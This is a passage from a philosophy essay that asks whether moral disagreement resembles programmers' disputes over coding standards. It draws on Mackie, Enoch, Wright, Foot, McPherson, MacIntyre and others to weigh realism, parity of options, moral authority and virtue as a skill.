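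They also don't prove that moral debate is of the same kind. Maya and Omar both want software that works, and either would rather accept the other's version than release nothing. Clara and David may have no shared end that could settle their dispute. Clara may also want more from an answer. If she lies awake wondering whether she has been too hard on Leo, she wants to know which verdict is right. She isn't asking what her plan is, and she may not be satisfied to hear that either verdict would fit her other commitments. A realist takes her question at face value. An anti-realist can say that she wants a view she would still hold if she knew more and had thought about it for longer. Maya and Omar's code review can't show whether the realist or the anti-realist has understood her.

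## Does lasting disagreement show that there is nothing to get right?

A question can stay open for a long time and still have an answer. Researchers had been testing indentation for almost fifty years before they had good evidence of how much it helps people read nested conditions. So even if Clara and David argued about Leo's lie for years without either of them giving way, that alone wouldn't show that there is no right answer. To judge that, we would need to know why they still disagreed.

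### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie, the error theorist, started from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, periods, and groups within a society. He didn't think that this alone disproved moral facts, because scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, and that moral disagreement has another source. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living that way because they saw that it was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, he found it implausible that one culture has access to the moral facts about marriage while another lacks it. He thought it more likely that monogamy developed in one place and not in the other for local reasons, and that people's moral views followed.

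Philosophers usually read this argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their moral opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, not an independent moral reality.
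3. So moral opinions don't reflect an independent moral reality.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that there are no moral facts. Monogamy could still be right or wrong even if people approve of it only because they grew up with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement therefore suggests a more modest use for Mackie's explanation. Some realists point out that moral views have converged on certain questions, such as slavery, and take this as evidence that people are discovering moral facts. If changing ways of life explain the agreement as well as the disagreement, these realists lose that evidence. Realists could still insist that there are moral facts which nobody's opinions reflect, but Enoch, himself a realist, thinks such facts would be "a very small comfort".

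### Which arguments from disagreement work

Enoch examines ten arguments from disagreement against realism and dismisses some of them quickly. One says that another culture's morality isn't mistaken, because it would be arrogant to call it mistaken. But arrogance is a reason not to say something, not evidence that it is false. Another says that there is no truth about whether slavery is wrong, because the ancient Greeks accepted it and we don't. This follows only if neither the Greeks nor we are mistaken, which a realist has no reason to grant.

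Some of the other arguments raise serious problems that would exist even if everybody agreed. Enoch thinks the hardest problem for his own kind of realism is explaining how our moral beliefs could come to match facts that don't depend on us. Disagreement makes this harder by ruling out some explanations. A realist can't easily claim, for instance, that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them.

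Enoch also considers the complaint that we have no agreed method for settling moral disputes, whereas two physicists who disagree about a theory can usually agree on an experiment that would decide between them. He accepts that ethics has no agreed method, but replies that this is only one more disagreement, about methods instead of verdicts, and that somebody would first have to show that disagreement counts against realism at all. He seems to dismiss the complaint too quickly, because the physicists' shared method gives us a reason to expect that further work will show who was wrong, and moral realists can't offer the same reason.

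Enoch takes Mackie's argument more seriously, as a challenge that realists have to answer. Part of his answer is that some moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts. Two cultures may treat their dead differently because they believe different things about what happens after death. But Enoch doubts that factual disagreement explains every moral disagreement, since nobody expects a Nazi to start supporting human rights after learning about the physiology of pain.

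Enoch puts more weight on self-interest. His example is the view of the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger that we ought to donate nearly everything we have to fighting famine. If they are right, the rest of us have a strong motive not to see it, because we would have to give up most of what we own or admit we are terrible people. People rarely have so much to lose over a mathematical conjecture, which may be why there is less disagreement in mathematics. Self-interest also helps predict which side people take. He says it would have been very surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it acceptable.

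This is a good explanation of disputes in which one side profits from its view, but it doesn't explain why Clara and David disagree, since neither would gain from Leo's lie. Mackie could also accept everything Enoch says about slavery, because people's interests depend on their way of life. Enoch acknowledges that an anti-realist can accept the explanation. He claims only that realists can explain the disagreement as well as their opponents can, and that our existing views about realism will partly determine which explanation we find better.

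Finally, Enoch warns that these arguments may defeat themselves. Philosophers disagree about moral realism as stubbornly as people disagree about abortion. If stubborn disagreement among intelligent people showed that a question had no true answer, there would be no truth about whether moral realism is false. This is a strong objection to that general principle, but Mackie relied instead on a particular explanation of moral disagreement, that people's moral opinions reflect the way they live. That explanation is much less plausible for philosophers' opinions about realism.

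### Cognitive command

If two cameras take conflicting pictures of the same scene, one of the cameras must be faulty or someone must have misused it. Wright (1995) argues in *Truth in Ethics* that moral realists have to say the same about moral judgement. If moral beliefs represent independent facts, then when two people's beliefs conflict, at least one of them must have overlooked something, reasoned badly or been unable to see the point.

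A subject has what Wright calls cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a cognitive shortcoming in at least one of the parties. He makes an exception for disagreements due to vagueness, such as disagreement over whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Arithmetic seems to have cognitive command, but comedy seems not to, since two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either having missed anything.

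Some coding disputes show that somebody has made a mistake, but others may not. If one programmer says that a function loses every tenth customer and another says it doesn't, somebody has misread the code or tested it badly. Somebody is also mistaken if they disagree about which of two layouts people read faster. But Maya and Omar agree about how quickly people can read and change each version of their function, yet they still disagree, and it isn't obvious that either has overlooked anything.

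Many moral disputes come from confusion, ignorance or prejudice, as Wright accepts. But a realist has to show that every moral dispute, apart from the vague cases, involves such a fault. Wright thinks this is unlikely for disputes about sexual morality, individual freedom, the status of animals, suicide and mercy killing.

It is hard to check whether he is right. Enoch imagines Joan and John, who do the same long calculation and get different results. Nothing suggests that either was tired or careless, but we conclude that one of them made a mistake because we already believe that a sum has only one correct answer. Enoch thinks a moral realist can reason the same way. If Dan and Dana disagree about whether the state should ban a drug, the realist can treat their disagreement as a reason to think that one of them has made a mistake. An anti-realist won't accept this, but he can't assume that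 neither has made a mistake without begging the question. Simon Blackburn, the expressivist, raised a similar worry about the test in a passage quoted in Wright's *Comrades against Quietism* (1998). He doubts that we could tell whether a disagreement involves a cognitive defect without first considering the arguments for expressivism.

Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, objects that every subject would pass this test. Whenever people disagree about a claim, they also disagree about whether the evidence supports it, so at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. On this view, even a disagreement about a joke involves a cognitive mistake. But the objection assumes that there is always a correct answer about what the evidence supports. Someone who doubts that there is a fact about whether Maya's function is clean will probably doubt that too.

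Joan and John's dispute still differs from Dan and Dana's. Joan and John can check each other's work, and people who do this usually find the slip. Enoch says we should believe there is a slip even if they don't find it. That is reasonable for a sum, partly because people have found so many slips before. When people check each other's moral reasoning, they sometimes find a contradiction or a false belief, but often only that they weigh things differently. So a realist has less reason to be confident that there is a hidden mistake in a moral dispute.

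There may still be something to get right even if morality lacks cognitive command. Wright suggests that an anti-realist can call a moral judgement true if people can justify it by the standards of moral thinking, and still could however much they learned and however carefully they thought. An anti-realist can also find fault with an opponent who has made no cognitive mistake. The fault would be a moral one, such as callousness, which people can recognise only if they already have a moral point of view.

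### Why mathematicians can both be right

Mathematicians sometimes disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, describes disputes about the axioms of set theory, the basic assumptions from which mathematicians can derive almost all the rest of mathematics. One axiom rules out sets that contain themselves. Some mathematicians think such sets would be pathological, while others find them useful and object to banning them.

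The best-known dispute is about the sizes of infinite collections. There are infinitely many whole numbers and infinitely many real numbers, which include endless decimals such as pi, but more real numbers than whole numbers. The Continuum Hypothesis is the claim that no infinite collection has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Some mathematicians have looked for new axioms that would settle the question, but they favour different ones, and the hypothesis is true under some and false under others.

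Pluralists such as Joel Hamkins think there are many universes of sets, all equally real. The Continuum Hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others. Two mathematicians who prefer different axioms may therefore both be describing something that exists independently of them, and disagree only about which universe is more beautiful or more useful to explore. Jonas argues only that pluralism is coherent, and that a realist about mathematics therefore doesn't have to find a mistake behind every dispute over axioms.

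This limits Enoch's comparison with mathematics but doesn't refute it. In his example, Joan and John disagree about a sum. Jonas agrees that arithmetic is about one particular structure, the natural numbers, so Joan and John can't both be right.

Jonas thinks moral realists can't use the same pluralist solution. Suppose Peter thinks that people who murder for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks they should be imprisoned for life. A pluralist would have to say that each is right in a different moral universe. If a moral universe is just the norms of some culture, moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If a moral universe consists of facts that don't depend on attitudes, realists will say that only one such universe is correct. Jonas adds that we use moral claims to decide what to do in the actual world. A court can't both execute a prisoner and spare him,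 whereas a mathematician can work with one kind of set and then another.

A court's need to settle on one rule does not show that one rule is true. Drivers also have to keep to the same side of the road, and no side is correct until they have chosen one. Jonas's stronger point is that Peter and Mary are talking about the same prisoner, whereas the two mathematicians may be talking about different sets.

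Programmers are sometimes in the mathematicians' position and sometimes in the court's. One company can forbid exceptions while another allows them, and both rules may be right for the code they cover. But Maya and Omar are arguing about a single function, so they can't each have their own version.

### When several answers are acceptable

A question can have more than one acceptable answer even if many answers are wrong. Maya's single function and Omar's three functions are both much better than a version that doesn't send the reminders. If neither is better than the other, it is natural to conclude that they are equally good.

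Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". Suppose Maya slightly improves her version by giving one variable a clearer name. If the two versions had been exactly equal, hers would now be better and Omar would have to give in. But he can reasonably refuse, because one clearer name doesn't settle how much quick reading matters compared with quick changes, so the versions weren't equal to begin with. Chang's own example is a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving.

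The same thing happens in ethics. Say Nadia has promised to spend the summer helping her sister with a new baby, and then her father breaks his hip. She can help only one of them, and a paid carer will look after the other competently but without much affection. It would be wrong to leave them both to carers and go to the beach. But perhaps neither her sister nor her father has the stronger claim. If the visit would also give her sister an extra hour of sleep a week, that is a small additional reason to go to her, but it doesn't settle the matter.

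A critic could say that Nadia's options can't be compared. Chang's reply, applied to the code, starts with a version of Omar's functions so bad that Maya's version is clearly better. Somebody then improves Omar's version in tiny steps until it matches what he actually wrote. Chang holds that one tiny improvement can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the final versions must be comparable too. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this may assume what Chang has to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, considers whether her reasoning is like the puzzle in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. If it is, "better" may be vague in these cases. On all three views, Nadia has no decisive reason to choose one version over the other, so the practical result for her is much the same.

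If the two versions of the function are on a par, Maya and Omar are both wrong to say that their own is better. Enoch makes a similar objection to realists who explain moral disputes by saying that the answer is indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, activists who are certain either way are mistaken, so the realist has two errors to explain instead of one. We would also expect thoughtful people to notice eventually that the question has no single answer and to stop insisting on theirs. Parity therefore fits Nadia's choice, which her family might discuss calmly, better than it fits the fiercest moral disputes.

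### What would count as evidence

The long uncertainty about indentation in code was largely due to small experiments that addressed the wrong questions. Lasting disagreement is therefore poor evidence that there is no answer if nobody has looked for one properly. Agreement, in turn, may come from shared training, since developers who had worked together at one company agreed about readability far more than a varied group did. Realists who cite moral agreement as evidence have to rule out that explanation too.

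If people disagree about capital punishment because they have different beliefs about whether executions deter murderers, or how often courts convict the innocent, then reliable figures should bring them closer together. If they accept the same figures and still disagree, the disagreement has another source. If that source is self-interest, people's views should vary with what they stand to lose, and people with nothing at stake should mostly agree.

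If Mackie is right, people's moral views will follow their upbringing, even where the interests that once supported those views have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example, which the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found in attitudes to violence in the American South. White southerners were more likely than northerners to approve of a harsh response to a minor insult. Cohen and Nisbett traced this to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for revenge discouraged cattle thieves. Most of the settlers' descendants have no cattle to protect. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues argue tentatively that this disagreement might survive even if everyone were well informed and reasoned well. Realists can reply that many of these people may never have examined their views systematically.

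The best evidence that people had overlooked an answer would be agreement that shared training couldn't explain. For example, people from several traditions, some of whom had supported executions and others opposed them, might consider the same arguments and independently reach the same verdict. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of such agreement, because people have been doing moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time. If several answers were acceptable, we would instead expect well-informed people to choose differently without thinking that the others had made a mistake, and small improvements to one option wouldn't change their minds.

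Wright suggests looking for evidence that doesn't depend on agreement. Ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish stay near the bottom and why somebody slips. Similarly, a bug explains why a program crashes, whatever the programmers believe. But the wrongness of executing someone seems to explain things only through people who recognise that it is wrong.

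Enoch's main argument for realism is instead that we can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are truths about what we ought to do. Nadia does seem to assume, as she thinks about her summer, that she could get it wrong. But she could deliberate just as seriously and conclude that going to either her sister or her father would be fine. So deliberating may commit her to thinking that some answers are wrong, but not that only one is right.

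## Do moral standards bind people in a way that coding standards do not?

Nadia can't escape her choice by deciding that she no longer cares about her family. Most people would still think she ought to help her sister or her father. But Omar can escape the argument about long functions by changing jobs or giving up programming, since his old team's rules would then give him no reason to do anything.

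Step 4 of the argument from coding standards claims that moral debates and debates about coding standards are similar in the respects that count. The most serious objection is that moral standards seem to be authoritative, while coding standards don't. An authoritative standard gives people reason to comply whether or not they care about the practice it belongs to. Moral standards also protect people who haven't joined anything. A stranger who collapses in the street has a claim to help from passers-by, although none of them has ever agreed on any rules with him.

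### How people treat moral and conventional rules

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to study whether children treat moral rules differently from conventions such as dress codes. In these experiments, an interviewer describes an act and asks whether it would be all right if somebody in charge allowed it. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies have found that preschoolers begin to make the distinction. They say that a child may call the teacher by her first name if she agrees, but that hitting is wrong even if teachers and parents permit it, "because it hurts". Across 18 studies of 2,707 children, averaging about seven years old, the difference between their judgments of moral rules and conventions was moderate. *Questioning origins* explains that Turiel concluded people learn early to treat moral norms as universal and conventions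 as local.

Daniel Kelly and his colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2007. They described a ship's officer who inflicts a harsh physical punishment on a sailor for falling asleep on watch. People condemned the officer if he served on a modern ship, but judged him less guilty, or not guilty at all, if he served on a sailing ship centuries ago, when such punishments were customary. This suggests that people sometimes let custom decide whether it is wrong to hurt someone. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests instead that people were excusing the officer without approving of the punishment. He may have sincerely followed the morality of his age, even if that morality was unjust. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask separately whether the punishment was wrong and how much the officer was to blame.

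A recent experiment raises a different problem, because the children did not treat unfairness like hitting. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed 16 short videos to each of 62 four-year-olds. In some, a child hit another child or tore up another child's picture. In others, a child wore pyjamas to school or took more chalk than someone else. The children rated every act on a nine-point scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very nice". They rated taking more chalk about as bad as wearing pyjamas, and both as less bad than acts like hitting. The result was the same for the 32 children who first heard that both children in the video had done equal work to bring the chalk outside.

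Yucel and colleagues put Turiel's question to the other 30 children. Most said that breaking even a convention would not be okay if the teacher allowed it. The interviewers asked only about acts that a child had already called bad, so children who saw nothing wrong with wearing pyjamas to school were not asked about that. The result may therefore exaggerate how strict four-year-olds are. Even so, the evidence that people treat direct harm as special is better than the evidence that they sort all rules into moral and conventional ones.

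Turiel's question also doesn't test authority in the sense that matters here. A child who doesn't care about the dress code still breaks it by wearing pyjamas, so a rule can depend on the teacher's permission and still apply whatever the child wants. And people may say that a rule holds regardless of permission without being moved by it. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by the psychologist James Blair, in which psychopaths tended to say that none of the bad acts would become acceptable, whoever allowed them. They gave the "moral" answer more often than other people did, but this is hardly evidence that they had more reason to behave well.

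### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Kant held that moral requirements are categorical imperatives, which apply to people regardless of what they want. A hypothetical imperative depends on a person's desires or interests. If we tell a traveller to take a certain train because we think she is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn that she is going somewhere else. But we don't withdraw a moral criticism when we learn that the person had no interest in behaving well.

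In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply to people regardless of what they want. Etiquette requires people to answer a formal third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think this is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't say "Sorry, I was mistaken" on learning that the member will resign tomorrow. Similarly, if Omar ignores his team's rules on his last day, his code still breaks them, however little he cares. In this sense, coding standards apply regardless of what people want, just as moral standards do.

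However, Omar may have no reason to follow the rules on his last day, and Foot asked why morality should be any different. She disagreed with the many philosophers who had said it is irrational to ignore morality. In her view, people are irrational when they defeat their own purposes, and someone with no moral purposes doesn't do that by acting immorally. Such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". If Leo had lied to his grandmother to get her money, he could have been wicked and still have got what he wanted.

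Foot suspected that moral rules feel inescapable partly because people teach them so strictly. Just as a person can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving, he can feel that he must do something when nothing compels him. In the same way, Yorgey, the programming teacher, still felt guilty about leaving out checks in contests where they served no purpose. His case shows that feeling guilty about something is poor evidence of a reason not to do it, but it doesn't show that moral guilt is usually misplaced.

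Kant thought that people who didn't act from respect for the moral law were always pursuing their own pleasure or happiness. Foot disagreed, because people can simply want others not to suffer, or care about truth and liberty. The citizens who held Leningrad through the German siege depended on one another's devotion to the city, but they weren't troubled by the thought that this devotion might have been lacking. Foot suggested that moral people could likewise think of themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

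On Foot's view, morality looks much more like a software project that volunteers maintain because they care about it. She could still condemn a person who didn't care, but she couldn't truthfully tell him that he had a reason to change. She thought people who insist he "ought" to care are trying to give the word "a magic force". She was right that the word wouldn't move him, but a realist claims only that he has a reason to change, which could be true even if he never acted on it.

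### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot eventually gave up this view. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Alex Voorhoeve (2009), she said her friend Warren Quinn had helped change her mind by asking why anyone should care so much about being rational if a perfectly rational person could behave despicably. Philosophers had usually begun with a theory of rationality, such as that rational people satisfy their desires as far as possible, and then tried to show that moral sacrifices could be rational too. Foot came to think they should instead judge theories of rationality by whether they allow for such sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose execution over service in the Nazi SS. She concluded that we should reject any theory that makes his choice look irrational.

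Foot also asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Most people think the smoker is foolish, even if he isn't acting against anything he wants now. Foot challenged Voorhoeve to explain why concern for one's own future should be part of rationality if justice and charity are not. This is a good argument against her own position in 1972, when she believed that self-interest gives people reasons regardless of what they desire, but that morality doesn't. It is weaker against someone who says that the smoker has no reason to stop unless he cares, or will come to care, about his health.

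Foot set out a new account in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An owl that can't see in the dark is defective because owls need good night vision to live as owls do. Human beings need courage, temperance and justice, so people who don't recognise the reasons these virtues involve are defective too. This standard applies even to people who reject it, because they can't stop being human. But an amoral man could accept that he is a defective human being and ask why he should care. Foot thought that his question made no sense, because he would be asking for a reason where no further reason can be given. In 1972 she had allowed people to ask the same question about etiquette, so she needed to show that human nature has an authority that etiquette lacks. Her account of what humans need helps to show which traits are virtues, but it is less clear that it answers the amoral man's question.

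### Formal and authoritative standards

Philosophers now often discuss Foot's problem by contrasting authoritative standards with merely formal ones, which sort acts into correct and incorrect but needn't give anyone a reason to comply. Formal standards are easy to invent. McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, makes up a rule that chess players must touch their noses whenever they make a move. It is clear whether a player has followed this rule, but also clear that a player can ignore it.

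To explain what more an authoritative standard would do, McPherson imagines someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, but that it would be prudent to take the money and run. If she then asks what she ought to do, she must be asking about something else, since she already knows what she ought to do morally and for her own good. McPherson thinks she wants a way of choosing that isn't arbitrary. Flipping a coin would be arbitrary, and so would choosing prudence because it is the prudent thing to follow, since morality may equally be the moral thing to follow. On this account, she ought, in the authoritative sense, to do whatever she would choose if she succeeded in choosing non-arbitrarily.

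This account explains what the question means, but not whether it has an answer. McPherson acknowledges that trying to choose non-arbitrarily might be like looking for the largest prime number, which people can do even though there isn't one. The account also leaves open whether the answer depends on a person's desires. So even if there is something this woman ought to do, a realist still has to show that it is the moral thing to do and that the answer would be the same if she didn't care.

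Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, objects to classing etiquette with rules that somebody has just made up. He calls a standard "in force" for a group if the group treats people who break it as open to criticism and regards being open to criticism as something to avoid. People accused of making illegal chess moves have a complete answer if they are playing draughts with chess pieces, but a rude guest has no such answer in saying he doesn't care about manners. Woods thinks a group has reason to respect the standards in force for it, and that its members usually have reason to do so because of their connection to the group.

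Google's C++ guide is in force at Google, so an engineer there may have some reason to follow a rule she would have voted against. Woods thinks etiquette and morality both give people exactly this kind of reason, and doubts that we need to believe in any further authority. But people have these reasons only if they belong to the group in the right way. The reasons can therefore explain much of the everyday weight of moral rules without showing that outsiders have reason to follow them.

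A group's standards can also be unjust. Woods accepts that Rosa Parks probably broke a norm then in force when she refused to sit at the back of the bus, but adds that she had overwhelming reason to break it. That reason cannot have come from the norm. Woods leaves open whether such reasons ultimately depend on values, desires or something else, which is what realists and anti-realists disagree about.

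Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a special kind of authority. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that moral reasons and reasons of etiquette differ in weight, not in kind, just as a life-changing lottery jackpot differs from a win at the local bingo only in the amount of money. They explain why people can ignore some codes by distinguishing reasons that everybody has from reasons that only some people have. The Mafia's code of silence gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it, whereas morality gives reasons to everyone. This account is simpler, but it assumes that everyone has moral reasons, which Foot denied in 1972.

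No one has given a widely accepted argument that any standard is authoritative. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that some philosophers deny that there are any authoritative facts, and that others find the idea unintelligible. They also raise the possibility that several equally good ideas of authority give conflicting answers. If so, a person could do what she really ought to do in one sense but not in another, and there might be no further sense in which to ask which one mattered.

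### Ends that nearly everyone shares

Anti-realists can try to explain morality's wide reach without claiming that it has authority. In the 1950s, before she compared morality with etiquette, Foot argued that everybody has reason to be just, much as everybody has reason to avoid injury. People use their hands for very different things, but they all need hands that work. Similarly, people with very different aims all need others to keep promises and not attack them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glaucon in Plato's *Republic* takes a similar view. He thinks people adopt principles of justice to secure peace, because they can't reliably impose their will on others and are often subject to the will of others.

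If this is right, morality resembles the coding standard of a project that almost nobody could leave without serious loss. Some coding rules apply fairly widely for the same reason. Almost anyone whose program takes input from strangers has reason to check that input, because hardly anyone wants to let attackers in.

A person can benefit from a practice and still gain by secretly breaking its rules. If Leo could have stolen from his grandmother without anyone finding out, his need for other people's honesty wouldn't have given him much reason to be honest himself. Foot first replied that we should consider the value of being a just person in general, not what someone gives up by a single just act. She later cited this problem as a reason for changing her view. Shared ends can therefore explain why nearly everyone has reason to support moral rules, but not why everyone always has reason to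 obey them.

### Goods that only a practice can provide

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a better explanation of why people follow standards when nobody is watching. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and goods that people can achieve only by taking part in it. He imagines a child who plays chess for sweets. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. But if she comes to value the analysis and imagination that chess requires, she would defeat only herself by cheating.

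Programming seems to be a practice in this sense. Suppose a teacher uses a program to mark students' work, and a student writes code that contains the expected answers without calculating them. The student gets the mark, just as the child gets the sweets, but doesn't get the satisfaction of having solved the problem. A student who wants that satisfaction has to accept standards she didn't choose and let better programmers tell her where she has gone wrong. MacIntyre thinks this requires virtues such as honesty, courage and justice.

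This makes programming more like morality than Foot's comparison with etiquette would suggest. Programmers who care about their craft aren't just obeying house rules, and their standards can change what they want. But the standards give no reason to act to someone who never cared about programming or has lost interest in it. MacIntyre also allows that some practices may be evil, so a practice's own standards can't be the final test of what its members should do. He therefore looks beyond particular practices to what makes a whole human life good. The standards of programming can't settle that, since one programmer may be right to give up the career and another may be right to make great sacrifices for it.

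### Standards that come from acting at all

A chess player who moves a knight diagonally has made a mistake by the standards of chess, and it would be puzzling if she said that she was playing chess but didn't care about its rules. She can stop playing chess, but perhaps nobody can stop acting. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard writes that human beings are "condemned to choice and action", and she therefore tries to derive moral standards from what it takes to be an agent, someone who chooses and acts.

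This approach goes further than the constructivism described earlier, in which people are bound by a procedure they have reason to accept. If it worked, even the amoral man would be committed to morality, because he too makes choices. But McPherson shares two doubts raised by the realist Enoch. It is unclear in what sense people can't stop being agents, and why the standards of an activity should have authority just because people can't stop doing it. McPherson asks us to imagine a game in which players compete to torture a puppy. Finding himself in the game doesn't give a player a reason to torture one, and being unable to leave wouldn't obviously give him a reason either, though it would make his situation worse.

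Moral standards are also difficult to derive from such general ones. Anyone who writes Python has to indent, but the rules of the language leave open almost everything that programmers argue about. Similarly, anyone who acts may have to choose some means to her ends and avoid contradictory plans, but a careful thief does both. Korsgaard has to show that agency also rules out theft, which is much harder.

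### The comparison with standards of belief

Realists can also reply that anti-realists who doubt moral authority should have the same doubts about standards for belief. Terence Cuneo makes roughly this argument in *The Normative Web* (2007). Suppose Maya runs a test and sees her function fail, but believes that it works because she wants to go home. It seems that she ought to believe it has failed, whatever she wants.

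1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

The first premise rests on the fact that moral facts and facts about reasons for belief both seem to apply to people regardless of their desires. An argument that such facts would be too strange to exist should therefore count equally against both. Denying the second premise is awkward, because if there are no reasons to believe anything, there is no reason to believe that moral realism is false.

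The main rebuttal is that the two kinds of fact aren't similar enough. Chris Heathwood, for example, argues that a claim about whether a belief is justified may just be a claim about how likely it is to be true, given the person's evidence. The failed test makes it very likely that Maya's function doesn't work, but this ordinary fact about evidence doesn't require her to care about the truth. If she does care, or if she needs to know before customers use the function, she has a reason to believe what the evidence supports. Anti-realists can then say, without relying on the kind of authority they reject, that the evidence makes their view likely.

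This rebuttal saves anti-realists from refuting themselves. But if it is right, whether people are bound to follow the evidence depends on what they want, and someone who prefers comforting beliefs may be making no mistake about what to do. People who find that hard to accept have some reason to think again about morality too. For those who accept it, the standards of belief are another example of standards that people can reason with carefully even though they may not bind everybody.

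### Safety rules for cars

Some coding rules seem to bind even programmers who don't care about them. MISRA C, a set of guidelines the car industry developed for programs written in C, forbids functions to call themselves. Programmers often use such functions in other software, for instance to search through folders that contain other folders. But each unfinished call takes up memory, and it can be hard to prove in advance that the memory won't run out. If it runs out in a program that controls a car's brakes, people may die.

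Suppose Omar goes to work for a carmaker, finds this rule fussy and plans to leave in a month. Even if he doesn't care about cars or what the company thinks of him, he still has reason to follow the rule, because it protects drivers and pedestrians. They have probably never heard of MISRA C. Resigning wouldn't free him of responsibility either. If he knows he has left a dangerous function in the braking software, he ought to tell somebody before he goes.

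This authority comes from the moral requirement not to put people at risk, rather than from the guidelines themselves. If Omar wrote the same function for a puzzle game, where it would endanger nobody, he would at most be breaking a house rule. The guidelines do add something, because engineers can learn from them what their colleagues will be relying on. A function that calls itself may be harmless on its own but dangerous if the people testing the car assume the code has no such functions. But teams may depart from most of the rules if they can justify the exception and record why it is safe, whereas they can't excuse themselves from caring about pedestrians in the same way.

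Many less dramatic coding rules also get some of their authority from morality. A programmer who leaves out the check on outside input may expose customers' medical records, and one who writes unreadable code for a hospital may make it harder for a colleague to fix a fault in time. When programmers argue about rules like these, they are partly arguing about morality.

This limits how far the comparison helps an anti-realist. He can't use the car rules to show that standards can be authoritative without moral facts, because whether those rules are authoritative depends on whether morality is. Rules with no moral stakes, such as those on tabs and spaces, don't show it either, because people can opt out of them. He can still argue that moral debate would have a point without moral facts, since a debate can have a point for the people in it without binding anyone else. But he needs a separate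 explanation of why Nadia can't opt out.

The car rules don't prove that the realist is right either. A programmer might not care whether pedestrians die and might be certain that nobody will ever trace a crash to him. Foot's 1972 view implies that he is a villain but may have no reason to follow the rule. A realist thinks that the danger to the pedestrians is a reason for him too, and that he is ignoring it.

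## Is moral competence a skill in the way programming is?

A programmer who doesn't care whether pedestrians die may still write excellent braking software. He may notice dangers that his colleagues miss and know how to prevent them. Hardly anyone would call him a good judge of right and wrong, even though moral competence, like programming, seems to involve noticing what matters and knowing what to do about it. Many ancient Greek philosophers thought that virtue, including honesty, kindness and courage, was a practical skill or very like one. If they were right, people could be better or worse at morality in much the same way as at programming. That would make moral debate more like debate over coding standards, as step 4 of the argument requires.

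### Two versions of the skill model

Stichter's *Virtue as a Skill* distinguishes three claims about how virtues relate to skills. The weakest is that virtues rely on skills, as generosity relies on being able to tell what people need. A stronger claim is that virtues have a structure like that of skills, so we can learn how people become good by studying how they become skilled. The strongest, which Stichter defends, is that virtues are skills and differ from other skills because they deal with moral matters.

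The philosopher Julia Annas helped revive the comparison in the 1990s. In a 1995 article, also called *Virtue as a Skill*, she argued that comparing virtue to a skill doesn't reduce it to unthinking habit. Ancient philosophers were interested in skills because a skilled person grasps the principles of a field and can reflect on whether a particular action is justified. In her book *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Annas compares virtue only with skills that people have to learn and that involve "the drive to aspire", by which she means wanting to understand why experts do things as they do, to act on one's own understanding, and to keep improving.

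A learner can copy what an expert does without seeing the point of it. A new programmer who copies a senior colleague's habit of writing short functions, but never asks what the habit is for, will also split up functions that were easier to read whole. Similarly, a child who has learned honesty only by imitation may tell a guest that his shirt is ugly.

Annas thinks wanting to improve is part of having such a skill, as well as a means of acquiring it. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, objects that the best builder in the world could lose all interest in getting better and still be the best. He seems to be right about builders. Annas's claim is more plausible about virtue, since people who think they have nothing left to learn about how to treat others are probably mistaken.

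Stichter relies instead on psychologists' research into how people become experts. Common estimates are about ten years, or 10,000 hours, but experience alone isn't enough. A programmer who builds the same kind of web page for ten years may get quicker at it without learning to do anything new. To improve, people need what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which they attempt something specific they can't yet do, look for feedback and correct their mistakes. They also have to learn to monitor their own work, because they usually don't have a coach with them. Their skill declines if they stop practising.

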